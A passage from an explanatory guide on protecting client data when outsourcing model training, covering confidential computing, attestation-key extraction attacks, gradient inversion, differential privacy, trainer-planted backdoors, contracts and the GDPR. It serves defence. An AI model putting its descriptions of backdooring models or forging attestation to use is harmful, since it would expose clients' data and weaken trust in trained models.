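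A model that sorts support messages by topic does not need customers' names, account numbers or passwords, so the client can remove them before sharing the messages. If the model needs to know which messages came from the same person, the client can replace each name with a random code and keep the list of codes to itself. Replacing phone numbers with their hashes is less safe, because there are only ten billion ten-digit numbers and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds.

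Records without names can still identify people. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, sex and full date of birth could single out 87% of Americans. Anyone with a list that links those details to names, such as a voter register, could match many of the records to names. Giving only the year of birth makes this much harder and rarely hurts the model. Free text is harder to clean, because a description of a rare illness can identify a patient even without a name.

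Sending only a sample exposes fewer people, though it doesn't protect those in the sample. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. A model's error rate often falls roughly as a power of the number of examples $n$. If it is proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, for instance, a client that sends half its data gets an error rate of 12.3% where the full dataset would have given 10%. The client can estimate the exponent for its task by training a small model in-house on samples of different sizes.

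A client can also train a generator on the real records and send the trainer only the synthetic records it produces. Generators tend to reproduce common patterns and lose rare ones, so a fraud detector trained on synthetic payments may miss the unusual frauds that matter most. A generator can also memorise a real record and copy it into its output, so the client should search the synthetic data for close matches with real records before sending it. If the client uses another company's language model to write the synthetic examples, that company sees the real records instead.

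With all of these methods, the client still has to trust the trainer with whatever remains in the dataset.

### Keeping custody

A client can store the data in its own cloud account and run the trainer's program there, on machines it rents, instead of sending the data to the trainer. The trainer's staff get access only where they need it. The client must still trust the trainer's program and the cloud provider, whose machines hold readable data while the job runs.

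The client can limit its decryption keys, like its storage keys, to a single job and set them to expire soon after the job is due to end. Even a key with narrow access can expose passwords stored among the data, as Cursor found.

The client should also block outgoing connections from the training machines, so that the program can't send data to its author. Error logs can expose data too, because programs often print the example that caused a crash, and the trainer's engineers will want to see the log. The finished model can still leak data, since malicious code or a tampered base model can store training examples in the weights.

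This arrangement needs little extra computing power, but the client needs staff who can run cloud machines, and the trainer has to be willing to hand over its software.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing aims to keep data secret even from the people who run the machines. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds, creating a protected area called a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell models, such as the B200, extend this protection to the GPU.

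A training job starts with attestation, which lets the client check which code is running. The processor hashes the software it loads at launch and signs the hash in a report, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain that the report has room for 64 bytes supplied from outside, typically a fresh random number, which prevents anyone from presenting an old report as new. The GPU produces its own report, and the client compares the hashes with those of the software it expects.

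A matching hash is useful only if it covers the right software. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the launch measurement on AMD's version of the technology typically includes only the virtual firmware, a small program that starts the machine. An extension adds the core of the operating system and its startup settings. The client has to make sure that the measurements cover everything up to and including the training program.

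Up to this point, the trainer holds only encrypted files. If the reports pass, the client's key server sends the decryption key in a form that only the attested virtual machine can read. The client can't take the key back, so a false report would expose the entire dataset.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The protected processor groups the data into batches, encrypts each batch for the GPU and adds a tag that reveals any alteration. The GPU checks the tag, decrypts the batch and trains on it. When several GPUs share the work, they also encrypt the gradients they send each other.

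When training ends, the program encrypts the finished weights for the client and the virtual machine shuts down, and the keys to its memory disappear with it. The trainer may keep the encrypted files but can't read them unless the client releases the data key again. This gives the client better evidence of deletion than a promise would, as long as the attested program didn't write a readable copy elsewhere.

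### What the protection costs

The slowdown from confidential computing can be modest when training on current hardware. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained two language models on a machine with eight B200s, with and without this protection.

| Model and number format | Time, protection off | Time, protection on | Increase |
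|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts, 16-bit or 8-bit | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts is a network that uses only some of its weights for each token. In all three cases, the extra time came from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, while the calculations inside each GPU ran as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have an interest in reporting little extra time. They did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker.

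Asad and Grunseid also ran their tests only within a single machine. With the protection on, GPUs in different machines can't exchange data directly and have to send it through both machines' main processors, so training a large model across many machines would probably slow down more.

Lee and colleagues found far larger slowdowns when each of four GPUs held a full copy of the model. After each batch, the GPUs pass pieces of their gradients around a ring until all of them have the total. With $N$ GPUs this takes $2(N-1)$ rounds, so four GPUs need six. Each round involves encryption and decryption. On average, training took 8.68 times as long as without protection, and for GPT-2-XL, an older language model, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger bundles brought that down to 3.03 times. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the B200s, because the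 models were different and the GPUs divided the work differently. A client should ask for a trial run of its own job before agreeing on a price.

If the trainer also hosts the finished model in protected mode, the protection adds overhead to every query. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5–20.2% when many requests arrive at once. Software can matter more than the chip. Asad and Grunseid cut the loss on a single B200 from over 35% to under 1% by changing how the serving program used the GPU.

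### Who the client still has to trust

The client has to trust the chip makers, and usually the cloud provider as well. Eisoldt and colleagues examined the leading providers' services and found that every provider kept control of critical parts of the software that clients have to trust. Some also intervened in the attestation process. If a client lets the provider check the attestation report, the client is still trusting the provider, which the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

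*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes a similar division of control on Nvidia's B300 systems, where the operator still launches the virtual machines, assigns GPUs to them and manages the switches that connect the GPUs. The client can verify that the GPU is in its protected mode and that the connections it can see are healthy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's system, found that the system encrypts commands to the GPU but leaves some of the bookkeeping data around them unencrypted. It also notes that proprietary components make the system hard for outsiders to examine.

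Sources disagree about whether data in the GPU's own memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid say it is on Blackwell GPUs, whereas *CloakLM* (2026) states that on both Blackwell and Hopper, the H100's generation, the hardware controls who can read the memory but stores its contents unencrypted. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can open the chip package, since the memory sits inside it next to the processor. An intruder who breaks in over the network faces the access controls either way.

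### Physical attacks on the protected memory

The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it sits on removable modules. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a memory module and its slot. These attacks work partly because current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted text until the key changes, so repeated patterns can reveal secrets.

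WireTap mainly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mainly lets an attacker alter data. The equipment costs about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News (2025). Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory that newer servers use.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their device for under $1,000 and used it to extract an attestation key from an Intel server whose status was up to date. With that key, they could sign reports for software that was not running in a protected area. They also passed Nvidia's attestation with a report from a different computer. A client's key server would accept such a report and send the data key to an ordinary machine, where the data can be read.

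The manufacturers don't consider this a flaw they have to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel points to an integrity mode on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't change the memory encryption on existing chips through an update, and according to *TEE Anchor*, waiting for robust new hardware is unrealistic as of 2026.

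How much this matters depends on who has physical access to the server. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the Battering RAM team works, warns that the attack could come through data-centre maintenance staff and leaves no trace. A trainer who owns the servers has plenty of time to install a device, while one who rents them from a large cloud company normally can't get near them. The client is therefore better protected if the trainer and the hardware's owner are separate companies. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a server is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from a list of known processors.

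Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root attestation secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A client should refuse processors with known vulnerabilities of this kind, even when their attestation reports look valid.

Confidential computing is still worth using against remote intruders and curious administrators, who are a more common danger than attackers who physically tamper with the hardware. It protects much less against a determined trainer that keeps the machines in its own building.

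### Computing on data that nobody can read

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. In secret sharing, the client splits every number $x$ into two random-looking parts and sends them to two different companies:

$$x = x_1 + x_2 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

Neither part alone gives any information about $x$. To add $x$ and $y$, each company adds its part of $x$ to its part of $y$, and the two results are parts of the sum.

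Multiplication requires communication. The companies start with shares of three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are random and nobody at either company knows them. They use their shares to compute and reveal $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are. They can then compute shares of the product, since

$$xy = c + db + ea + de$$

Each multiplication uses up a fresh set of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Training a network takes a huge number of multiplications, although the companies can do many at once. Simple steps such as replacing negative numbers with zero are also slow, because neither company can see whether a number is negative.

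The two companies can train the model without seeing the data or the weights, but the client has to trust them not to combine their shares. Many of the faster protocols also assume that both companies follow the instructions.

Speed is the main obstacle. In one of the most ambitious demonstrations of its time, a 2022 system called Piranha used secret sharing on GPUs to train VGG, an image network from 2014, in a little over a day. Without secret sharing, an ordinary GPU can do comparable training on small photographs in minutes, which suggests a slowdown of hundreds of times. Current language models have far more weights than VGG, so training one this way would be impractical for almost any client.

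Homomorphic encryption needs only one company, which calculates directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the client has the key to decrypt. The calculations add small errors to the encrypted numbers, and the company has to refresh the numbers before the errors grow too large, which takes a lot of computation. Training this way is generally even slower, so it is realistic mainly for small models or a small part of a larger one.

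### Federated training

In federated training, the training data stays on its owners' machines. The trainer sends out the current weights, each owner computes an update from its own data, and the trainer averages the updates. Several hospitals can build a model together this way without pooling their patients' records. A single client gains less, because it would have to compute the updates itself, which is most of the work it wanted to outsource.

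The updates can also reveal the data. A gradient computed from a single example can give that example away exactly, by the same arithmetic that makes data traps work. A gradient from several examples mixes them, but in 2019 researchers at MIT recovered images and text from small batches by searching for inputs that would produce the gradient $G$ they had observed:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \lVert \nabla_\Theta \mathcal{L}(x) - G \rVert^2$$

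Owners can hide their separate updates with random masks that cancel out. For example, one hospital adds a secret random number to its update and another subtracts the same number, so the trainer can learn only the total. But the trainer still chooses the weights it sends out, and a dishonest trainer can set them so that only one hospital's data produces an update. So the owners have to either trust the trainer to follow the protocol or check the weights they receive.

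### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one training example. A training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Suppose a model trained without a patient's record has a 1% chance of linking her name to her illness, perhaps by a lucky guess. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, adding her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the upper limit is almost 3,000 times 1%, which is above 100% and so guarantees nothing in this case, although the actual leak may be much smaller.

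$\delta$ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. A method that published each of 10,000 records with a probability of 0.001 would satisfy the definition with $\delta = 0.001$, yet it would expose about ten people. The definition also applies to single examples, so facts that recur get weaker protection. If a trade secret appears in 100 documents, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 for each document protects the secret only about as well as $\varepsilon = 100$ would.

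The usual method changes the training step. The trainer shortens each example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, adds up the $B$ gradients in the batch and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is noise drawn from a bell curve and $\sigma$ sets its size. More noise gives more privacy and a less accurate model, and small datasets and rare cases suffer most.

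If the trainer adds the noise for differential privacy during training, it has to see every raw example. The noise therefore protects the data from people who use the model, but not from the trainer. A dishonest trainer could also leave out the noise, and the client would have trouble telling from the model alone.

The client can hide its data from the trainer by adding the noise before sending the data. For a yes-or-no answer with $\varepsilon = 1$, the client sends the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The trainer can correct for the flipped answers when estimating how many people said yes, but if opinion is evenly split, it needs about 4.7 times as many records to get the same precision as with the true answers. This method is much harder to use on images and text. If the client divided $\varepsilon = 1$ evenly over the 3,072 values of a small colour photograph, and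 each value were a single yes or no, each would be correct only 50.008% of the time, so a model could learn almost nothing from such pictures.

### Secrecy and tampering

A trainer who can't read the data can still tamper with the model, because planting a backdoor only requires access to the weights. In secret sharing, a company can change the result by altering its shares unless the protocol includes extra checks, which make it slower. Secrecy can also make tampering harder to find, because an outside auditor can't search an encrypted dataset for 250 added documents.

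Attested code can help protect both the data and the model. The client writes or reviews a training program that checks the hash of the dataset, uses the client's seed and signs the hash of the finished weights. If the attestation is sound, the program can read data that the trainer can't, and the trainer can't swap the examples or edit the weights unnoticed. This takes far less computation than a mathematical proof of correct training. The client still has to review the program carefully, because attestation would also confirm that a program with a backdoor in its loss function ran as written. Both protections depend on the same attestation report, so a trainer with a stolen attestation key could read the data and tamper with the model in the same run.

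## What can contracts and law secure?

A contract can give the client the right to compensation and to end the deal, though it can't stop a trainer who holds a stolen attestation key. It can also forbid things that no technical measure controls, such as telling a competitor what the data revealed. To use any of these rights, the client must first discover and prove the breach.

### Why an accuracy guarantee is not enough

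Suppose a contract requires 88% accuracy on the client's validation set. The sign network with the flower backdoor met that requirement, so its trainer would have fulfilled the contract and could demand payment. The client also needs a promise about how the trainer made the model. The trainer could warrant that it used only the listed data, code, base model and seed, and added no behaviour that the client did not order.

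A working trigger proves only that the model has a backdoor. The backdoor may have come from the client's own dataset or from the base model. If repeating the training run exactly as the client ordered it produces a model without the backdoor, the client has much stronger evidence against the trainer.

Standard terms rarely include either promise. AWS (2026) supplies its services "as is" and does not guarantee that they are free of harmful components. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), which cover Tinker, exclude the company's liability for the creation of fine-tuned models. OpenAI warrants that its services match their documentation, but a client can infer little from that about how well its own model will perform.

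### What to demand, and how a breach would show

The table lists the main clauses a client could ask for, apart from liability.

| Clause | What would show a breach | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data for this job only | Storage logs with reads or copies outside the job | Trainer |
| No training of other models | Traces of the client's records in another model | Client, if it can query that model |
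| Named subcontractors only | Network or payment records that involve an unlisted company | Trainer |
| Vetted staff only | An access list with someone who was never vetted | Trainer |
| Deletion by a fixed date | A copy that surfaces later | Whoever has the copy |
| Client owns weights, logs and seed | Missing files at delivery | Client |
| Right to audit and re-run | A refusal, or a checkpoint that does not match | Client |
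| Incident notice within a set time | The gap between the trainer's first alert and its notice | Trainer |

A client can help enforce the ban on training other models by adding test records to its dataset. It writes 20 pairs of made-up records, with the two records in each pair differing only in a random code. It adds one record from each pair, chosen at random, to the dataset and keeps the other secret. When the trainer releases a new model, the client checks which record in each pair the model assigns a higher probability. A model not trained on the data should favour the included record in about 10 pairs, and will do so in 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

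This test requires a model that reports probabilities, and a trainer can weaken it by filtering out odd-looking records. The test also can't detect staff who read the data to learn what the client is building. If several companies receive the dataset, the client should give each one different codes, so that a positive result shows which company's copy was used.

The client should get written permission for the test, because looking for misconduct without it could breach the provider's terms. AWS bars its clients from trying to extract a model's weights or "reproduce the training data of AI Services", and a strict reading might cover this test. Together AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open-weight models, forbids unauthorised probing of its services for vulnerabilities.

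The client should take equal care over who owns the logs, because it can't recheck a training run without them. Thinking Machines Lab owns the technical and diagnostic information about a client's use of its service. Together AI claims system logs and performance metrics in aggregated or de-identified form. A training log might fall under either description, so the contract should explicitly require the trainer to deliver the logs, seed, checkpoints and hashes.

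Contracts can also limit a client's control over the model's weights. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Together AI owns whatever its staff deliver as professional services, which might include a custom model. On Bedrock, AWS gives the client exclusive use of its customised model but bans extracting the weights, so the client can't take the model elsewhere if the service ends. AWS generally promises 12 months' notice before it withdraws a major function that a client is using. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and, according to its *Deprecations*, is giving existing clients about eight months before it stops accepting new jobs from them.

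To help vet staff, the client can require a list of everyone who could read the data or change the weights, with the dates their access began and ended. At the Beijing company where an engineer deleted 89 terabytes, such a list might have helped the company find the old password before he used it.

When OpenAI is the client, it requires its subcontractors to apply specified safeguards to every system, person and process that handles confidential data (*Professional services security measures*, 2026). Few small clients have the bargaining power to insist on this, but they can attach a similar schedule to a negotiated contract.

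An incident clause should set a deadline in hours, starting from the trainer's first reasonable suspicion. Fireworks detected its second break-in on the day it happened, according to Inc. Russia, but Notion heard about it nine days later. Techzine's *OpenAI sees API data breach via Mixpanel hack* reports that in 2025 the analytics company Mixpanel shared the affected dataset with OpenAI 16 days after discovering a breach. Thinking Machines Lab promises notice "without undue delay", but only for breaches of personal data and only as far as privacy law requires, so the promise might not cover theft of source code or tampering with weights.

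### What four services promise

The next table compares published terms from Thinking Machines Lab (January 2026), Together AI (May 2026), AWS (June 2026) and OpenAI (May 2025). Large clients often negotiate their own.

| | Thinking Machines Lab | Together AI | AWS | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data use | No training on client data; may anonymise personal data for its own purposes | Client must choose "No" to rule out storage and training | Only to provide the service or comply with law | No use to improve services without explicit consent |
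| Retention | Deletes personal data on written direction | Stores nothing once the client has chosen "No"; earlier data unaffected | Leaves content in place for 30 days after most terminations | Deletes within 30 days of termination, with exceptions |
| Security | Lists measures, including encryption and hardware login tokens | Programme that follows industry standards | "Reasonable and appropriate measures"; client must configure its account safely | Published measures; client may leave if they weaken materially |
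| Audit | Once a year, with 30 days' notice and an agreed scope | None in the general terms | None in the main agreement | Copy of the latest audit report once a year |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' payments | 12 months' payments for the service concerned | 12 months' payments |

The audit rights concern the company's security in general. An auditor's report that staff use hardware tokens doesn't show which examples went into one client's training run, so a client that wants to repeat part of the run must negotiate that right separately.

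Two of the services also prohibit clients from uploading much of the data they might most want to protect. Thinking Machines Lab bars health and financial information, and Together AI bars medical records, birth dates and driver's licence numbers, among other things. A client that uploads such data breaks the contract, even if the trainer does nothing wrong.

A provider may also use subcontractors that a client would not expect. Thinking Machines Lab names four, including OpenAI, whose moderation service it uses. It gives 14 days' notice of changes to the list, and a client can object only on reasonable, documented grounds of security, confidentiality or privacy law. The company remains fully liable for a subcontractor's failures under EU and UK privacy law, but otherwise disclaims much of the responsibility for outside infrastructure. This disclaimer matters because the second Fireworks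 break-in began at a cloud provider.

The liability caps are small compared with the possible damage. A client that paid $20,000 over a year and lost the records of 150,000 people could recover at most 13 cents per person under a cap of 12 months' fees. AWS also excludes liability for the value of the client's content. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limits the company's liability for services still in testing to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

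The liability caps of Thinking Machines Lab, Together AI and OpenAI do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and Thinking Machines Lab's cap also does not apply to violations of the law. AWS's cap applies even in these cases, unless the law forbids a limit. OpenAI's cap still applies to ordinary breaches of confidentiality or security, although a client can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, for those breaches. If one employee plants a backdoor on purpose, the parties may well argue over whether the misconduct was the company's or only the employee's.

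Thinking Machines Lab and AWS both require the client to cover certain claims that outsiders bring over the client's use of the service. If a backdoored model injured someone who then sued both the client and the trainer, the client might have to pay for the trainer's defence, at least until it proved that the trainer was at fault.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

A trainer can show a client that a folder is empty, but cannot prove that no other copy of the files exists. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting the original won't show whether there are copies in a backup, on an engineer's laptop or with a subcontractor. A certificate of destruction therefore doesn't prove that every copy is gone. It is still useful, because a false certificate may be fraud, and a copy that surfaces later would show that it was false.

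The standard promises also have gaps. Thinking Machines Lab will certify in writing that it has destroyed confidential material, except for copies in its normal network backups. It keeps the client's content available for 30 days after the contract ends and may then delete it, so a client that wants deletion should ask for it in writing. A good deletion clause covers backups, logs, checkpoints and extra copies of the weights, since the weights can contain training data.

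A court can also override a deletion promise. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. The order covered many business clients who used OpenAI's programming interface, but not those with a zero-retention agreement. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A client can't remove this risk by contract, but a trainer can only be made to hand over data it has stored.

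### Personal data under the GDPR

If the training data identifies people, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the client rights that standard terms might otherwise leave out. The client is normally the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data, and the trainer is its processor. Under Article 28, the client may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so the client can itself violate the GDPR by choosing a trainer carelessly.

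Article 28 also requires a binding written contract. The trainer must follow the client's documented instructions, keep the data secure and bind everyone who handles it to confidentiality. It needs the client's written authorisation to use subcontractors and must impose the same duties on them. At the end it must delete or return the data, as the client chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy. It must also provide the information needed to show its compliance and allow audits, including inspections. Thinking Machines Lab's data processing agreement follows these requirements closely, though it limits how often the client can inspect.

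A processor must report a breach to the controller without undue delay. The controller generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the regulator. A trainer that reports late therefore doesn't necessarily put its client in violation, but it delays any warning to the people affected.

If a trainer uses a client's support chats to improve its own model, Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use. The trainer then needs its own legal basis and must inform the people in the chats. Using the data without a legal basis can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is twice the maximum for breaching Article 28. The people in the chats can also claim compensation directly from the trainer, and the liability cap in its contract with the client does not bind them.

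Regulators may also look at the model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. If someone could plausibly extract that data from the model, the duty to delete may extend to the weights. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs. A client's contract can likewise require the trainer to delete any model it builds with the client's data without permission.

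The GDPR protects only data about people, so a chip maker's production records or a company's source code usually need a different kind of protection.

### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law can protect training data only if its owner has tried to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 directive requires reasonable steps under the circumstances, and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act requires reasonable measures. A client can lose its claim by handing over the data carelessly, even if the trainer later misuses it.

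A provider's standard terms can affect whether a client's trade secrets stay legally protected. Under Together AI's general terms, neither party owes the other confidentiality unless they agree to it in writing. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a secret to someone with no duty to protect it ends the owner's property right in it. A client that uploaded its source code under those terms alone would therefore give the other side in a dispute a strong argument that it had lost that right. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, promises to keep trade secrets confidential indefinitely and other confidential information for five years after the agreement ends.

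A signed duty of confidentiality is the minimum. Access limits, marked files and a record of who received what would help show that the client took reasonable steps to protect the secret. If the client wins, a court can order the trainer to stop using the secret and pay damages. These remedies are often worth more to the client than the fees it could recover under a liability cap.

### The AI Act

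The EU's AI Act deals with tampering more directly for high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring. A client that has such a system developed and sells it under its own name is its "provider" under the Act, and most of the duties fall on the client rather than the trainer.

Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between this client and the companies that supply tools, services or components for the system, and the Act's preamble mentions model training as one such service. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the client needs to comply with the Act. This gives the client a legal reason to demand logs and access that a trainer might otherwise refuse. The Act also protects the trainer's trade secrets, so the two sides may still disagree about how much the trainer must reveal.

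Under Article 15(5), the system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter how it behaves. Where appropriate, the client must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pre-trained components. A trainer's employee is authorised to change the weights, so "unauthorised third parties" may not cover sabotage by insiders. The passage on poisoning isn't expressly limited to outsiders, so a cautious client would plan for attacks by both insiders and outsiders.

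Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, a client can ask for the same terms but can't claim that the Act already requires them.

### Official guidance

Government agencies have published more specific advice, most of it voluntary. In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on AI data security. They recommend tracking where data came from, using checksums and digital signatures to detect changes, and securely wiping storage media before reuse. A client that signs its dataset before the hand-over can later prove that a stored copy differs from what it sent, but it can't prove which copy the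 trainer used.

In 2023, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre led agencies from other countries in writing guidelines for developers. The guidelines advise developers to hold suppliers to the same security standards they set for themselves and, for critical systems, to be ready to switch if a supplier fails to meet them. To switch, a client needs the weights or at least a clean copy of the training data.

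EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards body ETSI, covers a system's whole life, from design to the disposal of data and models. Many of its provisions are worded as requirements, using "shall", but they bind only companies that choose to claim compliance or promise it in a contract. A client can make any provision binding by attaching it to the contract. A court or regulator might also consult the standard when deciding whether a company's security was reasonable.

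### Do contracts deter?

A trainer that weighs misconduct purely as a business decision should avoid it if

$$pL > G$$

where $G$ is what it would gain, $L$ is what it would lose if the client proved the misconduct, and $p$ is the chance of that happening. If $p$ is 2%, the loss has to be more than 50 times the gain. A cap of one year's fees would rarely be enough, although deliberate misuse might lift the cap and could cost the trainer many other clients.

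Some clients leave a supplier after a breach. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the 2025 breach and raised its security requirements for all its suppliers, Techzine reports. Notion stopped running models on Fireworks' servers, according to UA.News. But a breach may not hurt a supplier's business for long. After its two break-ins, Fireworks was negotiating a funding round that could value it at $30–40 billion, up from $17.5 billion in July, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by UNN. A break-in is also easier to forgive than deliberate misuse, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen to a trainer caught stealing data.

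Concern for reputation deters a trainer from misconduct only if other clients would hear about it. Thinking Machines Lab sends disputes to confidential arbitration, and OpenAI's agreement also requires arbitration. A client could win its case without the trainer's other clients learning what the trainer did.

For these reasons, contracts probably deter large, established trainers from company-wide misuse, which many employees would know about and any of them could report. They deter a single employee much less, because that person never signed the client's contract and may not expect anyone to notice. But contracts give the trainer's managers a financial reason to watch their staff.

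A client can tie payment to things it can check, for example by withholding part of the fee until it has the weights, the seed, the full log and checkpoints that match the hashes sent during the run. The contract can also treat a missing checkpoint as a breach and set fixed damages for it, so that the client doesn't have to prove what harm the gap concealed. The amount has to be proportionate, since courts in many countries will reduce an excessive penalty or refuse to enforce it.
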